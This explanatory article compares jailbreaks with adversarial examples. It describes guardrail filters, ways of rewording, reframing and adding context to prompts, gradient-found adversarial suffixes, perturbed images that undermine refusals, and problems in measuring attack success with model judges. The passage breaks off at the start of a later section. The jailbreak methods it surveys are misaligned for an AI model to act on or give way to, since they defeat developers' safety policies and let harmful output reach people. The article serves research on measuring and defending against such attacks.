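# How adversarial inputs and jailbreaks are related: changing keywords, framing and context to get past AI guardrails

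## Guardrails, adversarial inputs and jailbreaks: the terms

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that makes an AI model produce what its developer meant it to withhold. Most jailbreaks target chatbots, which run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to what a user types. An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong result. The idea is older than chatbots. Researchers attacked spam filters this way in 2004, and from 2013 they attacked image-recognition systems with changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice. Jailbreaks and adversarial inputs both involve looking for an input that a system handles badly, but researchers disagree about whether a jailbreak is a kind of adversarial input or a different problem with different remedies.

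### The parts of a guarded system

A guardrail is anything meant to stop an AI system from giving prohibited output. A well-protected chatbot has several, which apply in a fixed order. First, an input filter checks the prompt and can block it before the model receives it. If the prompt gets through, the model may refuse it, because its developer has trained it to refuse requests for prohibited output. An output filter then checks whatever the model writes and can withhold it from the user.

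Language models need safety training because they pick up harmful material while first learning to predict the next word across a huge collection of internet text. In safety training, developers train the model further on example answers that people have written and on people's choices between competing answers, so that a refusal becomes the likely reply to a harmful request. This curbs harmful abilities without necessarily removing them, which is why attackers try to recover them, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out. That report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the field's standard taxonomy.

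The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. A guard model is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that checks prompts or replies and blocks those it judges harmful. The one in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) writes a short plain-language assessment of the prompt, and a fixed rule then extracts a label (safe, unsafe or controversial) and the categories of risk. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on open AI and safety, lists two other kinds of filter: programmable guardrails, in which a developer writes rules for the conversation, and classifiers that are not language models. Companies add filters because safety training leaves gaps. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for the guard model built at the games company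 Roblox, which checks both a model's inputs and its outputs.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) sent 970 benchmark prompts to a small open model. With no filter, the model answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts (73.2%). With an input filter, the system answered only 17 (2.4%), but it also failed to answer 27 of the 250 safe prompts, up from 3 without the filter. A tiered version, which sent 79 of the 970 prompts on to an output review, answered 40 harmful prompts and turned away 10 safe ones. Because the test used one small model and ready-made benchmark prompts, it is weak evidence of how the same filter would perform against a determined attacker.

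### A worked example: the house sauce

Suppose a restaurant runs a chatbot that must not reveal its house sauce recipe. The input filter gives "secret" 2 points, "recipe" 1 point and every other word 0, and blocks any question that scores 2 or more.

| Question | Score | What the filter does | What it ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the secret recipe for the house sauce? | 3 | Blocks | Block |
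| What goes into the house sauce? | 0 | Passes | Block |
| What is the secret of a good pancake recipe? | 3 | Blocks | Pass |

Moving the threshold will not help, because the pancake question scores exactly as high as the request for the secret recipe. Any threshold that stops one stops the other, and the plain question about what goes into the sauce scores below both. The restaurant could add "sauce" to the list, but then a customer who asks whether the sauce is spicy gets no answer. Turning away the pancake question is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter, which is a real system, made the same kind of error when it stopped safe prompts.

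The restaurant has built a linear classifier, which adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. The spam filters that researchers attacked in 2004 were also linear classifiers. Modern guard models are far more complicated, and only experiments can show how much they still depend on particular words.

If a customer rewords a question on purpose and the filter passes it, the question is an adversarial input to the filter. It jailbreaks the chatbot only if the recipe then reaches the customer. The restaurant's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) may tell it to keep the recipe private, and the model may follow them. An output filter could also compare each reply with the recipe and block any that are too close.

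### What an attacker can change

The goal of a request is what the person asking would get if the system answered it. Here the goal is the recipe, and it stays the same however the customer asks. The customer can change the keywords, the framing or the context.

A keyword change replaces, misspells or encodes words, for example by using "what goes into" instead of "secret recipe". Vassilev and colleagues list synonyms, symbols in place of letters, ciphers and words split into pieces. They list translation into a less common language near these techniques, since it changes every word but keeps the request the same.

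Framing is the way someone presents the goal. The customer might ask for a short story or poem in which the cook prepares the sauce, or claim to speak for the owner. A familiar form is role-play, in which a user asks the model to adopt a character with different rules.

Context is what surrounds the request, including earlier turns of the conversation and facts about the user and their purpose. A customer could ask harmless questions about the kitchen for ten minutes and gradually work towards the sauce, a type of attack the NIST taxonomy records. Or the customer could mention a nut allergy before asking what the sauce contains. This case is awkward for the restaurant because an allergy, unlike a misspelling, is a good reason to answer at least part of the question.

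These categories overlap. A customer's claim to be the owner is framing if it is made up and a relevant fact about the user if it is true, and the chatbot usually can't tell which. In another important class of attack, a computer search finds a string of text, often meaningless to a person, that makes a refusal less likely when someone adds it to a request. These attacks don't fit well into any of the categories, because the string replaces no words in the request, tells no story and supplies no facts. Of all the attacks on chatbots, they look the most like the older attacks on image classifiers.

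### The formal definitions

For those older attacks researchers have an exact definition. Let f be a classifier and x an input that f labels correctly. An adversarial example, which is the research literature's term for an adversarial input, is an altered input x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The symbol δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. For a picture, the size can be the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 norm), the overall distance between the original and altered pictures (ℓ2), or the largest change to any one pixel value (ℓ∞). If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8 under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 8.

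The bound ensures that the correct label for x is also the correct label for x + δ. If the change is too small for a person to see, a picture of a stop sign is still a picture of a stop sign, and nobody has to label the altered picture again. Without the bound, an attacker could replace the stop sign with a speed limit sign, and a classifier that changed its answer would be right to do so.

This definition is harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and inserting just one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Vassilev and colleagues say that adversarial changes to text therefore have to preserve its meaning as well as be small.

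A jailbreak needs no bound. Let S be the whole guarded system, filters included, and let B be the set of outputs that the developer's policy prohibits. Then an input x is a jailbreak if

S(x) ∈ B,

that is, if the output breaks the policy. The input can be one line or forty pages. It need not resemble any other input, and there need be no original that somebody altered.

Without the bound, the correct answer can no longer be taken from a neighbouring input, so someone has to look at the output and decide whether the policy prohibits it. The definition also includes a case few people would call an attack, where a user makes a prohibited request in plain words and the system complies.

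Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a definition between the two. They start from a base prompt P, which states a harmful request outright, and define a jailbreak attack as a transformation τ that turns P into a new prompt P′. In the restaurant example, P is the question about the secret recipe and P′ might be the question about what goes into the sauce. As with the altered picture, there is an original, but there is no limit on how much P′ may differ from it. They also allow a transformation that changes nothing, so the definition covers the plain request. Success still depends on the response, judged against P.

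### How NIST classes the attacks

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) divides AI systems into predictive ones, which classify or estimate, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. It lists adversarial examples under predictive AI as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model to change its prediction. It treats these attacks as violations of integrity, meaning that the system fails at the job it was built for.

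NIST's taxonomy treats jailbreaks as attacks on generative systems. It calls an attack by the system's main user a direct prompting attack, and a jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. The attacker's objective is misuse, a category the taxonomy has only for generative systems. This makes sense because a chatbot that hands over the sauce recipe may have answered accurately and only broken its owner's rule, whereas a classifier that takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign has made a mistake.

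The division is not always clear. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", and a reworded prompt that gets a prohibited answer seems to qualify. Vassilev and colleagues also classify one attack on chatbots as evasion of text classifiers. The attack changes only how a forbidden word appears on the page. They argue that the distance in meaning between the original and altered prompts is zero, so the chatbot should have treated them alike. This argument applies the ε-bound to changes in meaning instead of changes in pixels. They also describe direct prompting attacks that use optimisation to search for an effective input, and liken these methods to those used for evasion.

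Real evasion attacks don't always keep to small changes either. In one of NIST's cases, a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition check, according to US prosecutors. In another, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. NIST calls the wig case evasion even though a wig is a visible change, so the small bound on δ is a better description of how researchers have usually studied these attacks than of what attackers do.

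Both branches of the taxonomy also include transfer, where an attack made against one model works against another. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model whose inner workings are public and then use it on a commercial system that only accepts queries.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The victim is often the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

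### Attack success rate and its judges

Researchers report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having got past the guardrail. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, each attempt counted is normally a goal, such as one harmful request in a test set. If the set contains 50 requests, the rate is the share of those 50 for which the attack succeeded. Some studies allow one response per goal, while others allow hundreds and count the goal as achieved if the judge counts any one of them as a success.

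The difference is large. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, even if it never improves. Real attacks often do improve after failed tries, so the calculation is only a guide, but a success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries.

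Researchers then have to decide what counts as a success. People can read the responses, but that is slow and expensive when a study produces thousands. Early studies instead counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Others used classifiers that detect toxic language, but these can miss harmful answers that are politely worded. Most recent studies use another language model to judge the responses, sometimes with a scoring guide.

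StrongREJECT, a widely used guide, asks the judge whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not) and how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

where s is the mark for specificity and c the mark for convincingness. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A response with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625, and would count as a success for Nguyen and colleagues, who set the bar at anything above 0.5.

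An attack's measured success rate can depend on how the responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, using 50 requests and three models. When they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, the attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). When a language model judged the responses using the StrongREJECT guide, the attacks succeeded in 4 (2.7%). Of 50 responses the researchers examined, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

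Model judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set, which the JADES team built, and 95.2% on the second. The judge from JailbreakBench, a common benchmark, did much worse on the second set, which contains harder cases because it leaves out explicit refusals. Only 64.7% of the responses it classified as successful jailbreaks had the same human label. The human labels also contain some noise, as Mu notes, and both sets are only in English.

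Errors like these can make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge catches 90% of the real successes on one system and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, the reported rate will be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16% on the other system, the reported rate will be 0.46. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreaking studies rarely measure how well the judge performs on each model separately. They also doubt that many published comparisons of attack success rates support the conclusions drawn from them.

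## The view that a jailbreak is an adversarial example

On one view, a jailbreak is an adversarial example aimed at a chatbot. Safety training teaches a model to answer some prompts and refuse others, so the model works partly as a classifier. If an attacker alters a harmful prompt without changing its goal, the right response is still a refusal. A model that answers makes the same sort of mistake as an image classifier that misreads a slightly altered stop sign. Much of the support for this view comes from the fact that researchers have found this weakness in one type of trained classifier after another.

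### From spam filters to image classifiers

The history begins with email. A Bayesian spam filter learns from past mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in wanted mail. In the simplest version, a message's score is the sum, over its words w, of

log [P(w | spam) / P(w | wanted mail)].

With logarithms to base 10, a word ten times as common in spam as in wanted mail adds 1 to the score, and a word ten times as common in wanted mail subtracts 1. A spammer whose message scores 3 can bring it down to 0 by disguising three words that add 1, so that the filter doesn't recognise them, or by including three more that subtract 1. Graham pointed out in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that these are the only two ways past such a filter. Spammers were already trying both, but his own filter was still catching more than 99.7% of spam.

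In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, spoke about these tricks at a conference at MIT. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports his examples of misspelled words that people read easily and simple filters miss. He had also looked for good words to add by sending himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words attached, according to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). He trained a second filter on the copies that got through, and it learned which words helped. This worked but was impractical for a real spammer, who would have had to find out which test messages had arrived.

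Attacks on chatbots use versions of both tricks. Misspelling is still a common way to change keywords, and adding good words was an early form of attaching meaningless strings to harmful requests, as researchers now do.

Many researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would resist attacks better than these word-counting filters. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked some of those classifiers, including neural networks, using the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output changes when each number in the input increases slightly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues then showed that deep networks, which had recently come to dominate image recognition, had the same weakness.

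A simplified calculation shows why a change too faint to see can be enough. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose that raising any one of them by 1 moves the classifier's score by only 0.00001, up for some and down for others, and that a shift of 5 would change the label. An attacker who moves every number by 8 (on a scale from 0 to 255), each in the direction that helps, shifts the score by

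150,528 × 8 × 0.00001 ≈ 12.

If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about √150,528 × 8 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.03. The picture would look equally noisy in both cases. The classifier would therefore look very reliable in a test with random noise, even though an attacker could easily change its answer. Deep networks behave roughly like this when the changes are small, although they don't simply add up their inputs.

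Researchers soon applied the idea to text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) lists attacks from 2017 and 2018 on models that answer questions, sort documents or judge whether a review is favourable. Some changed single letters and others swapped words for near-synonyms, so that a reader would still recognise a bad review as bad. The same kinds of changes can fool toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments. By the time chatbots with safety training appeared, researchers had been getting past text classifiers for almost twenty years.

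### Average behaviour and the worst case

Carlini and colleagues connected this work to research on safety training. Researchers often call a model aligned when training has made it follow its developer's intentions. Carlini and colleagues asked whether such a model stays aligned when a user deliberately looks for an input that makes it misbehave.

The argument depends on the difference between average and worst-case behaviour. Let h(x) be 1 if the model's reply to prompt x is prohibited and 0 if it isn't. Safety training in effect lowers the average of h over prompts like those in the training data, but an attacker needs only one x for which h(x) = 1. If one prompt in a billion gets a prohibited reply, the average is almost zero and ordinary users will probably never see the failure, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it as often as they like.

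This is why Carlini and colleagues don't accept good behaviour on ordinary prompts, or on human-written test prompts, as evidence of safety under attack. They used attacks mainly to measure the worst case and were less concerned with what a real attacker would do. Engineers have a similar reason to test a self-driving car in the most hostile conditions they can devise, even if they don't expect anyone to try to crash it. The worst case may not matter much for a chatbot that can only produce rude words, but it matters more for a system that could do serious damage with a single bad output.

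The argument doesn't prove that a bad prompt exists. Carlini and colleagues thought one did, partly because researchers over the previous decade had almost always been able to construct an adversarial example for any trained network and any behaviour they chose. The team then tried to find such inputs for chatbots.

### Why text is harder to search

An automated attack needs a number that improves as the search gets closer to its goal. With an image classifier, the attacker can use the probability of the wrong label. A chatbot has no single wrong output to aim at. For example, the restaurant's chatbot could give away its sauce recipe in thousands of different wordings. The attacker would also have to let the model write a long reply, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and then trace the prompt's effect back through every step.

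Carlini and colleagues therefore used the opening of the reply as a proxy for the real goal. Calculating the probability of a given opening takes only one pass through the model. The proxy is useful because a model that has begun a harmful reply tends to continue it without further help from the attacker.

The researchers counted a reply as toxic if it contained the target words anywhere, which is an imperfect measure. In one case, the model produced the targeted abusive phrase, then told the user it was joking and offered to help, but the attack still counted as a success. They found fewer than ten cases with this sort of problem.

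The other difficulty is that words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. The attacker has to replace one whole token with another, and a swap that looks promising according to the gradient may not work.

An attacker also has far more possible pictures than texts to choose from. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared a small picture with a text that takes up the same room in a model's input, 32 tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000³² = 10¹²⁸ possible texts, while there are about 10 to the power of 362,507 possible pictures. An attacker working with pictures can also move smoothly from one input to the next.

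### The first tests on chatbots

For their text experiments, Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from a public dataset and let two existing optimisers add up to 30 tokens to the user's side. The aim was to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. They tested three models, of which only Vicuna had been through safety training. The stronger of the two optimisers had these success rates:

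| Model | Training | Tokens added before the question | Tokens added after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No chat or safety training | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | Chat training only | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety training | 6% | 8% |

The weaker optimiser never did better than 1% on Vicuna. The low success rates could mean that Vicuna has very few bad inputs, which would be good news for safety training, since the drop from 61% to 8% came with the only model that had it. They could also mean that the optimisers are bad at finding those inputs.

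To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues tested the optimisers on problems known to have solutions, using GPT-2 and harmless text. After the word "Barack", for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama", but a few unusual lead-ins make it produce something else, such as a closing bracket. The researchers found such lead-ins by brute force, trying up to a million for each case, and then tested whether the optimisers could make the model produce the same rare output. Every case had a solution, so a sound attack should have solved 100% of them. The stronger optimiser solved 11.1% and the weaker one 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

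A search this poor says little when it fails. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a bypass exists for some prompt, and that the optimiser finds an existing bypass 11.1% of the time. After one failed search, the chance that a bypass exists is still

(0.5 × 0.889) / (0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that the attacks were weak and left open whether the models were robust. They hadn't measured the optimisers' hit rate on Vicuna because brute force would have taken too much compute. They argued that GPT-2 is the easier target, so an optimiser that fails on it is unlikely to do well against a model with safety training. This seems reasonable, but it only removes the evidence for robustness, without showing that Vicuna had adversarial text inputs that a better search would find.

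### Pictures as the bridge

Some chatbots also accept pictures, which lets an attacker use methods researchers had already developed against image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues tried this on four open models, or model versions, that combine a language model with an image encoder. They succeeded every time with small changes to the picture, whatever the conversation was about.

One of these systems, Mini GPT-4, was built by adding vision to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The same language model that had mostly withstood text attacks therefore failed completely once the attacker could use pixels. This is the paper's best evidence that safety training had left the model's worst-case behaviour largely unchanged. Carlini and colleagues conjectured from this result that a better text optimiser would also succeed.

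Attacks that work with pictures may not work with text. An image encoder turns a picture into a series of numbers that the language model processes as it does words, but these numbers can take values that no word produces. A harmful reply to a picture proves that some series of numbers gets past the model's safety training, but there may be no text that produces similar numbers. Vicuna's safety training also included no pictures, so the attack could have worked because the training didn't cover them.

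Qi and colleagues used one picture to undermine a model's refusals in general. They altered a photograph of a panda so that the model became more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. They then showed the model the altered picture together with various harmful requests in plain text.

In one example, the model refused a request for hate speech in 98% of 100 sampled replies when given the original panda picture, and complied in 83% when given the altered one. The altered picture also worked for requests unrelated to the 66 sentences. For a request about committing a violent crime, the model refused 70% of the time with the original picture and complied 78% of the time with the altered one. Qi and colleagues found the same general effect in three open models, and pictures made for one could work on another.

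The altered panda fits both formal definitions given earlier. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so this was the kind of bounded change that image researchers study. The request stayed the same word for word, and the model should have refused it with either picture. Because the model's output also broke its developer's policy, the altered panda was both an adversarial example and part of a jailbreak. At least some jailbreaks are therefore adversarial examples in the strict sense, and the dispute is over how far this extends to text-only attacks.

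Qi and colleagues also built a text version of their attack, with the same aim and the same number of tokens as the picture. It took about 12 times as much computation.

### Automatically found suffixes

The better text optimiser arrived in July 2023, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues, who included Carlini and Nasr. It searches automatically for suffixes, which are short and usually meaningless strings added after a request. Adding a suffix leaves the request itself, and therefore its goal, unchanged.

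The hardest task was to make a model output one exact harmful sentence. On Vicuna, the new search succeeded for 88 of 100 sentences, compared with 25 for the best earlier optimiser. On Llama-2, a more resistant model, the new search succeeded for 57 and the earlier optimiser for 3. These comparisons are fairer than comparing the 88% with the 8% from Carlini and colleagues, who tested their optimisers on a different task.

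Zou and colleagues also looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They tuned one on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. The best earlier optimiser also reached 98% on Vicuna, but only 35% on Llama-2.

The finding that attacks transfer between models attracted the most attention. The team tuned suffixes on small open models and tested them on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests.

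| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column makes the attack look more effective than it is, because it allows four attempts at each request, and PaLM-2 also had eight chances to give a bad answer to each prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for GPT-4 is 53.6%. Even so, the single suffixes showed that a string tuned on one company's model could work on another's.

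The transfer may show less than it seems to. Zou and colleagues suggest that it was strongest on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If so, some of the transfer came from similarities between particular models. Also, where the automatically generated suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers changed ordinary words in the remaining requests by hand, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered.

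Such suffixes do much worse against recent commercial models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that strings tuned on a small Qwen model kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested prompt injection, so the rates for jailbreaks could differ.

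Old suffixes can also stop working when a model changes. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that had often worked on three older open models never worked after the researchers gave those models a little extra defensive training. But an attacker with a copy of the retrained model can search for new suffixes. As in the first text experiments, the failure of one attack doesn't show that a stronger one would fail.

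### What to expect if the view is right

If jailbreaks are adversarial examples, nearly every harmful request that a system refuses should have a bypass close to it, meaning a short addition that makes the system produce something its developer prohibits. The suffix that worked on 98 of 100 new requests fits this prediction. The main objection to the view is that many jailbreaks are long stories or conversations with no limit on their size, so "close" lacks the clear meaning it has for a suffix or an altered picture.

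This prediction is much easier to confirm than to refute, because one successful string shows that a bypass exists, while a thousand failed searches may only mean that the search was poor. Low attack success rates on recent models therefore offer developers little reassurance unless they know how good the attacks were. Zou and colleagues note that in image recognition, developers almost never use the best defences against altered pictures, because these defences are slow, make the classifier less accurate on normal pictures and usually stop only a narrow range of attacks. In their summary of the work, they say it is unclear whether anyone can ever fully fix the problem in chatbots.

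The text that bypasses the guardrails also doesn't have to mean anything to a human. An attacker who follows the gradient looks for whatever changes the model's output, whether or not it forms a sentence, so checking prompts for suspicious stories or false claims would miss some attacks. Readable attacks can work better than meaningless strings, however. Hofer and colleagues found that readable text written by another language model succeeded 45.2% of the time on the small Qwen model, compared with 24.1% for the strings. The adversarial-example view allows for readable attacks but doesn't explain why they would succeed more often.

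Finally, if jailbreaks are adversarial examples, they should transfer between models, as altered pictures often do between image classifiers. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found transfer between requests and between models, but it depended heavily on the model, the request and the suffix. Together with the very low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, this suggests that a suffix often exploits the details of one family of models rather than a weakness common to all safety-trained models, which should have produced more transfer.

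## The view that jailbreaks are gaps in what safety training taught

The adversarial-example view does not explain why a readable prompt often works better than a meaningless string. On another view, a jailbreak is a request that safety training did not prepare the model to refuse. Such gaps remain because developers can train on only a limited number of examples and want the model to be helpful as well as safe. Someone who guesses where the gaps are can write a jailbreak in ordinary language.

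The view comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt asked why safety training fails. They gave two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which researchers still use to classify jailbreaks.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and give useful answers, but also to refuse some requests. These aims conflict when someone asks for prohibited output, and the reply then depends on which part of the training has more influence. An attacker can ask for the same output but add text that makes an answer seem more useful.

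The restaurant's chatbot can serve as an illustration. Suppose it picks whichever reply has the highest value of

helpfulness − λ × harm,

where λ is the weight that training gave to avoiding harm. Let λ be 1, and let a plain request for the sauce recipe have helpfulness 2 and harm 3. Answering scores −1 and refusing scores 0, so the chatbot refuses. Now a customer asks for a complete shopping list to cook the whole meal at home. A list with the sauce ingredients has helpfulness 8 and harm 3, which makes 5. A list without them has helpfulness 4 and no harm, which makes 4. The chatbot gives the ingredients away, although they are as secret as they were before.

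Raising λ to 2 would fix this, because the complete list would then score only 2. But suppose another customer asks whether the sauce contains nuts, and the answer has helpfulness 3 and harm 2. Its score falls from 1 to −1, so the chatbot refuses a reasonable question. Real chatbots don't calculate such scores as they write, but developers reward them in training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which creates a similar trade-off. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes competing objectives as a problem of optimising two things at once, and notes that researchers are still looking for the best available compromises.

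### Mismatched generalization

A language model first learns languages, codes and literary styles from an enormous range of text. Safety training uses far fewer examples. If the model's refusals don't generalize as widely as its abilities, it will understand some inputs well enough to answer them but won't have learned to refuse them.

Suppose the restaurant's owner trains the chatbot to protect the recipe using only questions in English. A customer asks for it in Welsh, which the model learned from web pages, and gets the recipe in Welsh. The request worked because the owner's training never covered Welsh. The customer gave no reason for wanting the recipe and didn't make an answer seem more useful.

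This kind of gap can grow as models improve, since a model that couldn't read Welsh couldn't have answered the question. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

Peláez-González and colleagues describe competing objectives and mismatched generalization as regions of text. Competing objectives arise where the responses that the safety-training data marks as helpful overlap with those it marks as harmful. Mismatched generalization arises in text from the first stage of training that falls outside both groups. The researchers add a third cause, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful group with too few examples to teach the model reliably. They expect small adversarial changes to work best there.

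The addition suggests that Wei and colleagues' two causes don't cover everything, but it also extends the theory to attacks like the automatically found suffixes. A suffix would work because the training data contained few examples like it, much as the Welsh question worked because the data contained none. A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because image classifiers mislabel slightly altered pictures even of things that appear thousands of times in their training data.

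In practice the causes are hard to separate. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the success of harmful requests written as poems mainly to mismatched generalization, because poetry is common in the first stage of training and rare in safety training. It attributes the success of requests hidden in stories mainly to competing objectives, because the prompt seems to ask for a legitimate interpretation of a text, but adds that both causes probably operate together. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), however, reports separate scores for each kind of attack, which seems to assume that a tester can tell from the prompt which kind an attack is.

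Both labels are also easy to apply once the result is known, because one can simply infer from a poem's success or failure whether safety training covered poems. A better test would be to count how often each style appears in the safety-training data and use the counts to predict which styles will get past the model. Outside researchers usually can't do this for commercial models, because companies rarely publish that data. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) took the success of combined techniques against one open model as support for mismatched generalization, but their test was small and did not measure what the model's safety training had covered.

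### Whether a wrongly granted request is an error

Wei and colleagues distinguished jailbreaks, which are meant to elicit an unsafe capability, from adversarial examples, which are meant to make the model commit an error. NIST's taxonomy similarly separates misuse from integrity violations.

Whether the distinction holds depends on what counts as an error. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", defines it broadly in his talk *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if it isn't a slightly altered version of another input. A mistake is a departure from some standard of correct behaviour. When the task is recognising objects, human perception is only the best available approximation to that standard. For a chatbot, the obvious standard is the developer's policy. If the chatbot answers a request that the policy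 requires it to refuse, it has made a mistake, and a prompt designed to cause this is an adversarial example.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the same definition and complain that research on defences had concentrated on tiny changes that few real attackers would care about. They list five limits that an attacker might work under:

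| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that a person can't tell |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content, such as working malware |
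| No limit | Anything at all |

One example is a person who illegally streams a boxing match and has to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video. The person can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. The altered video is still an adversarial example, even though the change is obvious. Similarly, someone attempting a jailbreak will read the answer and doesn't care how odd the prompt looks, so they have no reason to keep the change small.

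So a wrongly granted request is also an error, but there is still some truth in Wei and colleagues' distinction. The chatbot's mistake is to answer at all, and the attacker gains nothing unless the answer is good. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign may be content with any wrong label, but someone who wants the sauce recipe needs a chatbot that can still write it out correctly. An attack that makes the chatbot produce nonsense has therefore failed.

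The distinction matters less for a guard model, which only has to sort prompts or replies into safe and unsafe. If it lets a harmful prompt through, it has made an ordinary classification error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that such filters share the weaknesses of other neural networks. The same bypass can therefore be both a classification error in the filter and a misuse of the abilities of the model behind it.

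An attacker can also reach a prohibited goal without causing any single error. The customer might ask on different days whether the sauce contains vinegar, how long it simmers and how much garlic goes in. The chatbot could be right to answer each question, and the customer would still end up with most of the recipe. Gilmer and colleagues say that adversarial examples may leave out something important about the system's security if an attacker has an easier way to succeed that needs no labelling error. Splitting a request into harmless parts seems to be one such way, unless the developer judges the whole series of questions together.

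### Why jailbreaks have no natural bound

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a stronger argument for treating the two problems separately, based on what makes an output wrong.

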